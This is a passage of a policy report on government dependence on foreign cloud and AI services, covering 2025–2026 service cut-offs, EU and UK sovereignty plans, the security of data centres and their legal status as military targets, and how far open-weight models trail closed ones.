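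Under the CLOUD Act, American investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read the content of messages. The Act gives providers a specific right to object when an order would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the European Union doesn't. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened.

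The United States uses export controls or sanctions to suspend a service, and no judge has to approve either in advance. When the Treasury puts a foreigner on its main sanctions list, American companies generally have to stop serving that person. The CLOUD Act does not let officials suspend a service.

Governments need different defences against foreign demands for their data and against losing service. Encryption can protect a ministry's files from an American warrant, but it doesn't help if the provider closes the account. Keeping a second copy with another provider solves that problem, but it slightly increases the risk from warrants because a second company could be ordered to hand over the files.

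### Three cut-offs in 2025

Microsoft was the supplier in the three best-known cases of 2025, but a different authority was behind each one.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigation of Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Nobody disputes that he was disconnected because of the sanctions, but Microsoft and the Associated Press disagree about who did it. The Associated Press wrote that Microsoft had cancelled the account. Microsoft said that it never stopped serving the court and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection. It is therefore possible that the court itself closed the account under pressure.

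The sanctions were later extended to the court's judges. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) says that one of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, no longer has access to American digital services. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a state-owned German company.

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, a few days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Neither the United States nor India had sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, alleging that Microsoft had cut off paid services without notice, and Microsoft restored them within days. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. It has not publicly explained in detail why it thought European law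 required the cut-off, and the quick reversal suggests that it had been more cautious than necessary.

The case is awkward for European governments that see themselves only as potential victims of such disruptions. An American supplier interrupted an Indian company's email because of a European decision, which affected the supplier because it also does business in Europe.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets had reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, kept a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft said that its review supported parts of the reporting and that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It reviewed its business records and said it had not looked at the customer's data. Microsoft was enforcing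 its own policy, and no government had ordered it to act. How the military used the calls, including whether they helped it choose targets for air strikes, remains disputed.

None of these cases involved an entire government losing its cloud. Even the French council, which calls the June suspension the arrival of the "kill switch", thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software is unlikely. The cases are better evidence of a risk to people and organisations that a powerful government or the supplier singles out.

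### Allied reactions to the June suspension

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days and affected friendly countries as well as rivals. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The shutdown also revived calls in India for domestic models (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026, *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*).

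Brussels negotiated with the White House for access to a private company's product. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the users that lost Mythos. It also says ENISA was still discussing access a few days earlier, so the agency may have lost promised access rather than a working service. Downing Street asked for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to the same article. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister said only that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation.

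Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of that debate, shows that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. Early access helped officials warn British companies about the risks but gave those companies no right to keep using the models.

The immediate damage was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available and that European public services had not yet built American models deeply into their work. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals and financial firms whose tools suddenly stopped working, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few can have relied on it for anything critical. A similar order in 2030, against models that process hospital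 referrals or tax returns, could do far more harm.

### Taking a sovereign cloud apart

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service built so that a foreign government or company cannot read the data stored on it or shut it down. Providers use the term loosely, and some products sold as sovereign clouds protect against only one of these dangers.

Storing data domestically puts the servers under the protection of local police and courts. But it does little to block a US government order to an American provider, which must hand over data it controls, whether in Frankfurt or Virginia.

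If the customer holds the only encryption keys, the provider can hand over stored files only in encrypted form. However, computers generally have to decrypt data to work on it. For a language model to summarise a medical record, for example, the record has to be briefly readable in the machine's memory. Some chips can shield that memory from the cloud operator, but the customer then has to trust the chipmaker, which is usually American.

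Local administrators who run a cloud service can refuse an instruction from abroad, but this only stops the instruction if foreign colleagues don't have the same passwords. The administrators also still answer to the company's owners.

A locally owned cloud operator has no foreign parent company to give it orders. In France, for example, Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. If the owner also does business in the United States, American authorities may still have some influence over it.

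S3NS and Bleu still depend on Google and Microsoft, respectively, for software licences and updates. French ownership doesn't remove this dependence, because American export controls apply to the software as well as to the company that sells it.

**Chips.** Nearly all advanced AI chips are American designs, and most come from factories in Taiwan.

The table's last column compares these parts with the four CADA "assurance levels" set out in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

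| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | Would the EU require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored at home | Seizure of the machines by foreign police | CLOUD Act orders to an American provider; suspension | From Level 1, unless the customer chooses otherwise |
| Customer holds the only keys | Handover of readable stored files | Access to data in use; suspension | No, though keys must be in the EU from Level 2 |
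| Local operating staff | Routine control from abroad | Orders from a foreign parent; hidden functions in software | Staff in the EU from Level 2, EU citizens from Level 3 |
| Local ownership | Orders through a foreign parent | Loss of foreign software and chips | Level 3, with an exception; Level 4 without one |
| Software that local engineers can maintain | Remote shutdown; loss of updates | Loss of new chips | Partly from Level 2, fully at Level 4 |
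| Local chips or a stock of spares | Breakdown soon after supplies stop | Falling behind as the stock ages | No |

The last row is the most surprising, because the Commission left hardware out of the criteria, so a cloud could reach Level 4 using only Nvidia chips. The omission was probably unavoidable, since banning foreign AI chips would have left Level 4 clouds with almost no AI computing power.

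### Why a local copy ages

A ministry may run American software on its own machines, disconnected from the internet. If Washington then bans further supply, the software will keep working at first, unless its maker must regularly renew its license. Within a few weeks, the maker will have fixed security flaws in the versions it sells elsewhere, but the ministry's version will still have them. The ministry's engineers could write their own fixes only if they had the source code and understood it.

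The hardware lasts longer but not indefinitely. Meta reported that faulty chips or chip memory caused 220 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. If every interruption had meant replacing a chip, about 9% of the chips would have needed replacing in a year. At that rate, a ministry with 1,000 chips and no spares would have about 750 left after three years. The real losses would probably be smaller, because some faults only need a restart.

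A local copy of a model has one advantage over other software, because its weights keep working after updates end. But developers of closed frontier models seldom give anyone a copy. Claude Gov, which Anthropic can't see or alter after delivery, shows that they can do so for a government they trust. The United States currently has no general licence requirement for exporting weights, though BIS could impose a requirement on a single company by letter. A sovereign cloud with neither a copy of a closed model nor a good open-weight model would still depend on hosted access for its AI.

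### The European plans

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026, nine days before the suspension. Public bodies would have to buy cloud services of at least Level 1, and each member state would assess which activities need Levels 2 to 4. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* says defence and national security work may fall under Level 4. According to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the definition of a cloud service includes remotely hosted AI systems. The act would therefore cover a ministry that subscribes to Claude. Private companies would not have to follow the levels.

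An American-owned provider could reach Level 2, but it would have to prove that its parent can't disrupt the service, read the data or make it obey American sanctions that European law doesn't recognise. It is hard to see how a provider could prove this while its parent writes the software. About a fifth of public-sector work should fall under Level 2, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

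Level 3 requires European control, except for providers from countries that the Commission has recognised. Mondaq lists three of the conditions for recognition: the country must have data protection that the EU considers adequate, keep its market open to European clouds, and be unable to compel providers to disrupt a service. After June, the United States would have great difficulty meeting the last condition. Eurosmart's *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), from a European digital security industry group, calls for removing the exception. Doing so would also help the European companies that compete for these contracts.

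The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text of CADA, and Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. CADA offers no protection until it is adopted. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* points out that it could also push public bodies towards certified providers that can't handle demanding AI work.

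The Commission therefore also wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the sums it hopes to raise:

- €200 billion for data centres by 2036
- €120 billion for semiconductors
- €100 billion for cloud, AI and "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing centres
- €2 billion over seven years for open-source software

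Most of these are targets for attracting investment, much of it private, rather than money the EU has set aside. In November, Xinhua reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had told EU leaders that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion.

The Commission originally planned for each gigafactory to have around 100,000 advanced chips. Seven of that size, with chips like Nvidia's B200, would have about as much computing power as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. They would be a large addition for Europe, but they would arrive years later and many customers would share them. The chips would also come mainly from American companies, so Europe would still depend on those companies, though for occasional deliveries rather than a daily service. That is still an improvement, because chips already installed in Europe would keep running if deliveries stopped.

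### What Britain means by sovereignty

Britain has not required its public bodies to buy sovereign clouds. In the Lords debate, the minister described sovereignty as "leverage over key parts of the value chain", meaning that Britain should make some things that other countries can't do without. The government is putting £500 million into British AI companies through a sovereign AI fund and £1.1 billion into an AI hardware plan, which includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chips.

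Anthropic had agreed by May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in a single computing cluster, according to AI Frontiers. The whole £1.6 billion would cover less than two months of that. The British strategy is sensible for a country that can't outspend the American laboratories, but this kind of leverage takes years to build. British start-ups haven't yet produced their chips in volume, so nobody depends on them.

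RUSI reports that a coalition including the arms makers BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the House of Lords that the institute could produce a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", according to Hansard. The minister promised to take the proposal back to her department.

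His figure is plausible for a modest model. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3 would cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. But V3 came out in 2024, and a similar model today would be far behind the systems that Washington switched off in June. It could draft letters for a government department, but it would be much worse than Mythos at finding flaws in a power company's software.

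### American promises

American companies and officials want to keep these customers by reassuring them. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it "to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe" (quoted by RUSI). It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to run its services if it lost in court.

Microsoft's promise to sue has some value, because a company with its resources could delay or defeat a badly reasoned order. But filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend an order, so customers would stay connected only if a judge acted quickly or the company defied the government in the meantime. Anthropic had at most 90 minutes in June and chose to negotiate. Microsoft's promise also seems to concern operations across Europe, so it may not help one sanctioned prosecutor. For a ministry, the code in Switzerland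 could matter more than the lawsuit, but only if the partners have practised using it.

In July 2025, an American executive order required the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems, to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Groups of companies can propose packages that include chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government can give the ones it selects diplomatic and financial support.

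A country without its own AI industry could get a working system much sooner by buying the package than by building one. However, every layer would come from companies under the same government, and the exports remain subject to American export controls. After the June suspension, such a buyer should at least ask what happens to the package if Washington restricts one part of it.

### Independence, several suppliers or a guarantee

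No European country can soon afford full independence, though it would offer the best protection. According to AI Frontiers, Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Europe would also need its own advanced chip factories. In the meantime, its companies would have to use weaker tools or keep depending on foreign ones.

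Using several suppliers is cheaper, but it protects against a government order only if different governments have authority over them. If two American clouds each have a 1% chance per year of a long technical failure, and the failures are independent, using both reduces the chance of losing everything to technical faults from 1% to 0.01%. If there is also a 1% chance per year of an American order that stops both, that risk stays at 1%. Replacing one of the two with a European provider would remove most of it, as long as the provider didn't run on the same American software. The customer would also have to rehearse the switch and keep its data in a form that both providers could use. EU law already helps a little, since it requires cloud providers to let customers move and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for the switch.

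A contract alone can't guarantee a country continued access to the best foreign models, because the supplier has to obey its own government and most contracts excuse it for doing so. It can still secure notice of a cutoff where the law allows it, help moving to another supplier, and the right to keep running a local copy of the model.

A treaty could bind the US government itself. The CLOUD Act agreements with Britain and Australia show that Washington will accept rules on how it and an ally get data from each other's companies, but no comparable agreement covers the suspension of services. Such an agreement could require consultation before a cut-off, exempt hospitals and cyberdefence teams, and end any suspension on a set date unless both sides agree to extend it. The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for its essential security, which was supposedly the reason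 for the June order. Fixed procedures and deadlines would therefore probably be worth more than a general promise of access.

Allies would need something to offer in return for access. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe host more of the data centres that American laboratories need and coordinate with Japan, South Korea and other countries that supply parts of the chip industry. This could make American officials more careful, but retaliation through the chip industry is slow. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, American laboratories might not feel the shortage for a year or two, while a Dutch hospital could lose its AI model on the day of an American cutoff. Losing business in Europe may not deter Washington either, since in June it accepted a shutdown that hurt American customers for more than two weeks.

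The right choice therefore depends on the service. An emergency call centre has to work every day but can manage with a less capable model, so it should have one running locally before anything goes wrong. A ministry's email can move to another provider, as Khan's did, if someone has kept a copy of the mailboxes. A national cyberdefence team has the hardest problem because it needs models as good as the attackers', and for now most of those are American. For that team, even an imperfect negotiated guarantee is worth pursuing.

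## Data centres as defended assets and as targets

Guaranteed access to a model is of little use if the data centre that runs it stops working. Fires and heatwaves can stop a service as completely as a government order can, and drones did so in March 2026. Armed forces also rent computing power from the same companies that serve banks and hospitals. This gives their governments more reason to protect the data centres, and gives enemies more reason, and sometimes a legal right, to attack them.

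### What official status brings

Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024. It had not added a sector since space and defence in 2015, according to the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*. The status gave the industry a dedicated team of senior officials, priority access to the security agencies and help with coordinating the emergency services. It covers both the buildings and the cloud companies that use them.

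In March 2026, the UK government acknowledged in *Data centres* that data centres still faced no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would introduce some for sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, enough to power roughly 800 H100 chips. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for data centres that a company runs only for itself. Operators would have to manage risks and report serious incidents and near misses. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could inspect sites and impose fines.

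The operator would have to submit a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, then warn affected customers, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill is not yet law, and the House of Lords is due to consider it again on 7 December. It exempts services that handle secret or top secret government data, so Ofcom would not oversee the most sensitive military work.

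The United States still has no separate critical infrastructure sector for data centres, though the president could create one by amending a 2024 memorandum. Recognised sectors get confidential channels for exchanging information with the government and some free security services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. The American Security Project says that designating data centres as a sector would let the government apply incident-reporting rules specifically to them. It also says that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

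In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a broader critical infrastructure sector that would include frontier models and AI hardware. The group wants the cybersecurity agency CISA to lead it, though SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

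Closer information sharing also has critics. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry groups have spent months pushing for AI companies and federal law enforcement to share more information on US citizens. Some of the danger is real, since attackers have used homemade explosives against data centres' power equipment. But most people who oppose a new data centre only go to meetings and hold signs. A designation could protect them by limiting the sharing to specific threats of violence or intrusion.

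Singapore will require about two-thirds of its 70 data centres to hold licences under a law its parliament passed in October 2026, and the regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore, according to Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*.

### The strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, as Amazon confirmed in a statement reported in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting damaged more equipment.

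Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and networks. Customers who want a reliable service spread it over several zones in case one fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time. About 60 Amazon services went down, and people had trouble using banking, payment and food-delivery apps. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, according to *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (Capacity, 2026).

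On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore resources and data kept only in one of the Emirati zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon as saying most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or data that remained accessible. Amazon promised an update "in the coming months" but gave no date for reopening.

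The military effect of the attacks is unknown. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work, but there is no public evidence that the attacks hindered any army, according to The Intercept (2026). American rules normally require contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on military premises, so these sites are less likely to have held much of it. However, forces that need fast results have a reason to run AI models nearby.

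On 5 March, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. One was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard, according to SMEX, a digital rights group. Six days later, an Iranian news agency published a list of dozens of "enemy technology infrastructure" sites in the region, including some belonging to Microsoft and Google. An American company with a data centre on such a list can't be sure the US government will protect it, because no legal framework sets out what the government owes to privately owned sites abroad.

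### Accidents, and an evacuation

Accidents can interrupt service for more people than the Gulf strikes did, but usually for much less time. On 20 October 2025, a fault in software that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted the company's largest cloud region, in Virginia. Banks, messaging apps and government websites in many countries failed. Amazon found the cause within hours and restored normal service after about 15 hours, because the machines and data were intact.

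A fire can damage a data centre much as a drone strike would. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 public systems offline. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, because the government had kept no copy elsewhere. In the British heatwave of July 2022, the heat caused two data centres serving one NHS trust to fail, so the second could not act as a backup for the first. Most clinical computer systems went down at three hospitals, and the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology.

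Hackers can also attack a data centre's computers or the utilities it depends on. In 2024, hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have destroyed the contents of a data centre used by the Russian military. The American Security Project describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group, spent ten months inside the network of a small Massachusetts electricity and water utility. Many data centres depend on local utilities with few IT staff for these services.

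Ukraine showed in 2022 that a country at war can move its data out of its enemy's reach. About a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament relaxed a law that had kept much government data in the country. Amazon then sent in portable storage devices through Poland, and by the end of the year had helped move more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) from ministries, universities and companies. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its operations abroad in under 45 days. Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile attack had targeted a government data centre.

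Some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf had no such copy when the drones arrived. Moving an AI service would also have been harder than moving a land registry, because the new site needs thousands of available chips, which a government may have to take from other customers.

### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets a two-part test for an objective:

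1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes "an effective contribution to military action".
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the same test binds them as customary law. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies it to cloud computing. A site's status depends on how an army uses or will use that particular building, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon doesn't make every Amazon site a target. A site that stores military intelligence or runs a targeting model easily meets the first part of the test. The second part is harder to meet, because the attacker needs a concrete advantage, not a speculative one.

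The prevailing view is that an attacker who doubts whether a building is civilian must presume that it is. Iranian state television reported that the purpose of the Gulf strikes was "to identify the role of these centres" in enemy operations. That would be an unlawful reason, because an attacker must establish a site's role before striking it. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that such strikes risk being indiscriminate and unlawful. But a final judgment on the Gulf strikes would require knowing who used the sites and what Iran knew about them.

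Even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

Lawyers disagree about how to apply this to a data centre that hospitals and an army share. The United States and Israel think the whole building becomes a military objective, so the loss of the civilian servers inside it doesn't count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks that loss does count. Both sides would count people killed or injured, including patients who foreseeably die because a hospital loses its records, but not mere inconvenience, such as being unable to check a bank balance.

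### A hypothetical strike

Suppose two countries are at war, and the defender's air force rents 1,000 of the 10,000 chips in a commercial data centre. It uses them to search drone footage for artillery targets. Six hospitals keep their patient records in the same building, where twelve technicians work at night. If the building burns, the air force can restart its system elsewhere in eight hours, but the hospitals will need three days. The attacker has intercepted the drone footage on its way to the building and plans to send its army across a river at dawn.

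The building passes the first part of the test because its chips help the defender aim its guns. It also passes the second part, because losing the system for eight hours would make the crossing safer for the attacker's troops, so it is a military objective.

The attacker's planners must next judge whether the strike is proportionate. They expect the missile to kill the twelve technicians and the hospital failure to kill perhaps five patients. In the ICRC's view, they must also count the destruction of the hospitals' servers. The law has no formula for comparing 17 deaths with a safer river crossing. Many military lawyers would probably approve the strike if the crossing is a major operation and the strike could save hundreds of the attacker's soldiers, but they probably shouldn't if it is a small raid.

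Finally, the planners must consider precautions. If hackers could lock the air force out of its account for the same eight hours, with little risk of failure, the planners would have to try that instead of the missile.

Small changes to the facts can change the result.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The air force has a contract with the cloud company but doesn't use this building | Unlawful, because the building is civilian |
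| The attacker only suspects military use | Unlawful without better information |
| The air force trained its model here last year and now runs it elsewhere | Unlawful, unless it is going to use the building again |
| Another site takes over within seconds and no crossing is planned | Still a military objective, but the deaths are probably excessive |

An attacker may not know that a data centre serves hospitals, because cloud companies rarely disclose which customers use which building. The law requires planners to weigh only the harm they could foresee, so this secrecy leaves the hospitals' patients with less protection. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack could cause. That could restrain an enemy that respects the law, but it would also help one that wants to hurt civilians.

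### Keeping armies and hospitals apart

The law also requires the defender to take feasible steps to protect its civilians from attack, which can mean keeping military work off the machines that hospitals use. South Korea built a separate defence data centre, so when North Korean hackers attacked it, civilian services were unaffected. Israel argues that large technology companies offer computing power it couldn't get from state-owned sites alone.

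Cloud companies often separate customers only by software. An air force and a hospital may have different passwords and virtual machines on the same physical server, and their work may move to other servers overnight. This usually keeps customers out of each other's data, but it doesn't protect the hospital's services if a missile hits the building. Hickey and colleagues say that many companies can't yet physically separate military and civilian work. It may be more practical to keep military work out of buildings that run medical services, even if it still shares buildings with online shops.

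The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", an electronic version of the red cross that would mark hospitals' systems as protected. It might stop a careful hacker, but it doesn't solve the problem of a building that contains both a marked server and a targeting system.

Customers may have to bear their own losses after a strike, since many contracts excuse a supplier that can't perform because of war. Some of the supplier's staff could also lose their legal protection from attack. Civilians lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities, and an enemy might argue that an engineer who refines a targeting model is doing so. An engineer who repairs a data centre's cooling system has a much better claim to protection.

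### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists think the vulnerability of data centres could help keep the peace. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper argues that if a state came close to building AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would sabotage the project, fearing that the state might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. Because every state can expect such sabotage, the paper argues, none would make the attempt.

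"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals deters states from seeking AI dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. To keep deterrence stable, the paper recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear, build large AI data centres away from cities and consider inspections.

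Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), reply that governments can't tell when to act against a rival's AI project. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show how close the work inside is to a breakthrough. A government could strike a harmless project by mistake or miss a dangerous one that needed less computing power than expected. Hendrycks has answered that deterrence can work without an exact threshold, as it did with nuclear weapons. But both sides in the Cold War could recognise a nuclear attack, and governments have not agreed on what a forbidden AI project looks like.

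The amount of damage is also difficult to control. Developers regularly save the state of a training run, so an attack on the machines may destroy only a few hours of work. Suppose a run is spread equally over four sites and has 90 days left. If a rival destroys one site, the other three will need 120 days, a delay of one month. To delay the project for longer, the rival would have to hit several sites at once, and probably the stored copies of the weights too. The victim could easily take that for the start of a war. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also doubt that such threats would be stable.

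The Gulf strikes show that cheap drones can disable a data centre for more than half a year. They provide little evidence about deterrence, because Iran was already at war and did not claim to be slowing an AI project. A threat of covert sabotage seems the most believable, but the victim might mistake the sabotage for an ordinary fault, and a state that doesn't know it has been punished has no reason to stop.

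### What protection costs

The American Security Project estimates that by 2030 the United States will need at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI computing capacity and $2 billion in physical and cyber defences. Both estimates are rough, and the source cited for the second is a property adviser's guide to construction costs, but spare computing capacity clearly costs far more than physical and cyber defences.

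The cheapest protection is a second copy of the data in another region. Assuming storage costs $23 per terabyte per month, keeping a copy of a petabyte costs about $276,000 a year. A second copy would have prevented the permanent losses in the Emirates. Some customers can't make one because their government requires the data to stay in the country. Such a rule may protect privacy in peacetime, but Ukraine had to change its rule before it could move its records to safety abroad.

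Keeping a service running also takes spare chips, but fewer of them if the service is spread across more sites. If a service needs 10,000 working chips, runs on *n* sites and must survive the loss of any *k* of them, it needs 10,000 × *n* ÷ (*n* − *k*) chips in total.

| Sites | Sites it can lose | Chips needed | Extra cost per year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1 | 15,000 | $88 million |
| 3 | 2 | 30,000 | $350 million |
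| 5 | 1 | 12,500 | $44 million |
| 5 | 2 | 16,667 | $117 million |

A service with three sites and enough spare chips to cover one failure would have only half the chips it needs if it lost two sites, as happened in the Emirates. Five sites with enough spare chips to cover two failures would take only about 11% more chips in total. The sites also need to be far enough apart that one war or heatwave won't affect them all. The extra sites need buildings and power connections, which the table leaves out, and a shortage of electricity already limits new construction in the United States.

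A dedicated military data centre mainly protects civilians, by removing the reason to attack the buildings they use. The chips alone would cost $300 million, assuming 10,000 at $30,000 each. The army gains guards and security-cleared staff, but it still needs a second site because an enemy can identify the first more easily and destroy it with fewer legal doubts.

Building data centres on federal land costs the government less, because private companies pay for the buildings. In July 2025 President Trump ordered departments to offer suitable sites to data centre developers, and the Energy Department chose four, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Such sites may already have power lines, as well as fences and guards that help against thieves and saboteurs but not much against missiles. Putting a data centre for civilian customers on an active military base could expose it to attacks meant for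 the base. Burying a data centre would protect it better from missiles, and the Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The power and cooling equipment above ground would still need protection.

Apart from guards and vetted staff, these measures do little to stop a thief from copying a model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND describe 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They thought the highest level was not yet possible and would take years of work with government help. Their recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access to them and limiting how fast data can leave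 the machines.

Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre is fairly cheap. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte if each parameter uses 8 bits. A thief could copy that in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second it would take more than nine days, which gives the security team a better chance of noticing. But the limit must leave enough bandwidth for the model's answers to customers, and it doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

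Protecting a model's weights from theft can conflict with keeping the service running. A model hosted at five sites is more likely to survive a drone strike than a model hosted at one, but spies then have five places to steal the weights from. A hospital's appointment system should probably run an open-weight model at several sites, since the weights are already public. For a model like Mythos 5, a few well-guarded sites are better, because service can be restored after an outage but stolen weights can't be recovered.

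## What those cut off can use instead

Denying someone access to a model delays them only until they get an equivalent. A government has to weigh that delay against whatever allies, defenders and domestic companies lose in the meantime. The benefit ends once an equally good open-weight model is released, because anyone can download it and nobody can recall the copies. The value of denying access therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

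### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag by finding when a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight one. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. Government testers compare individual models, as in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* covers only hacking skills. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from private ones. All the models named in the table are Chinese.

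| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Several | General, public tests | 4–6 |
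| *How far behind are open models* | Several | General, private tests | 8–10 |

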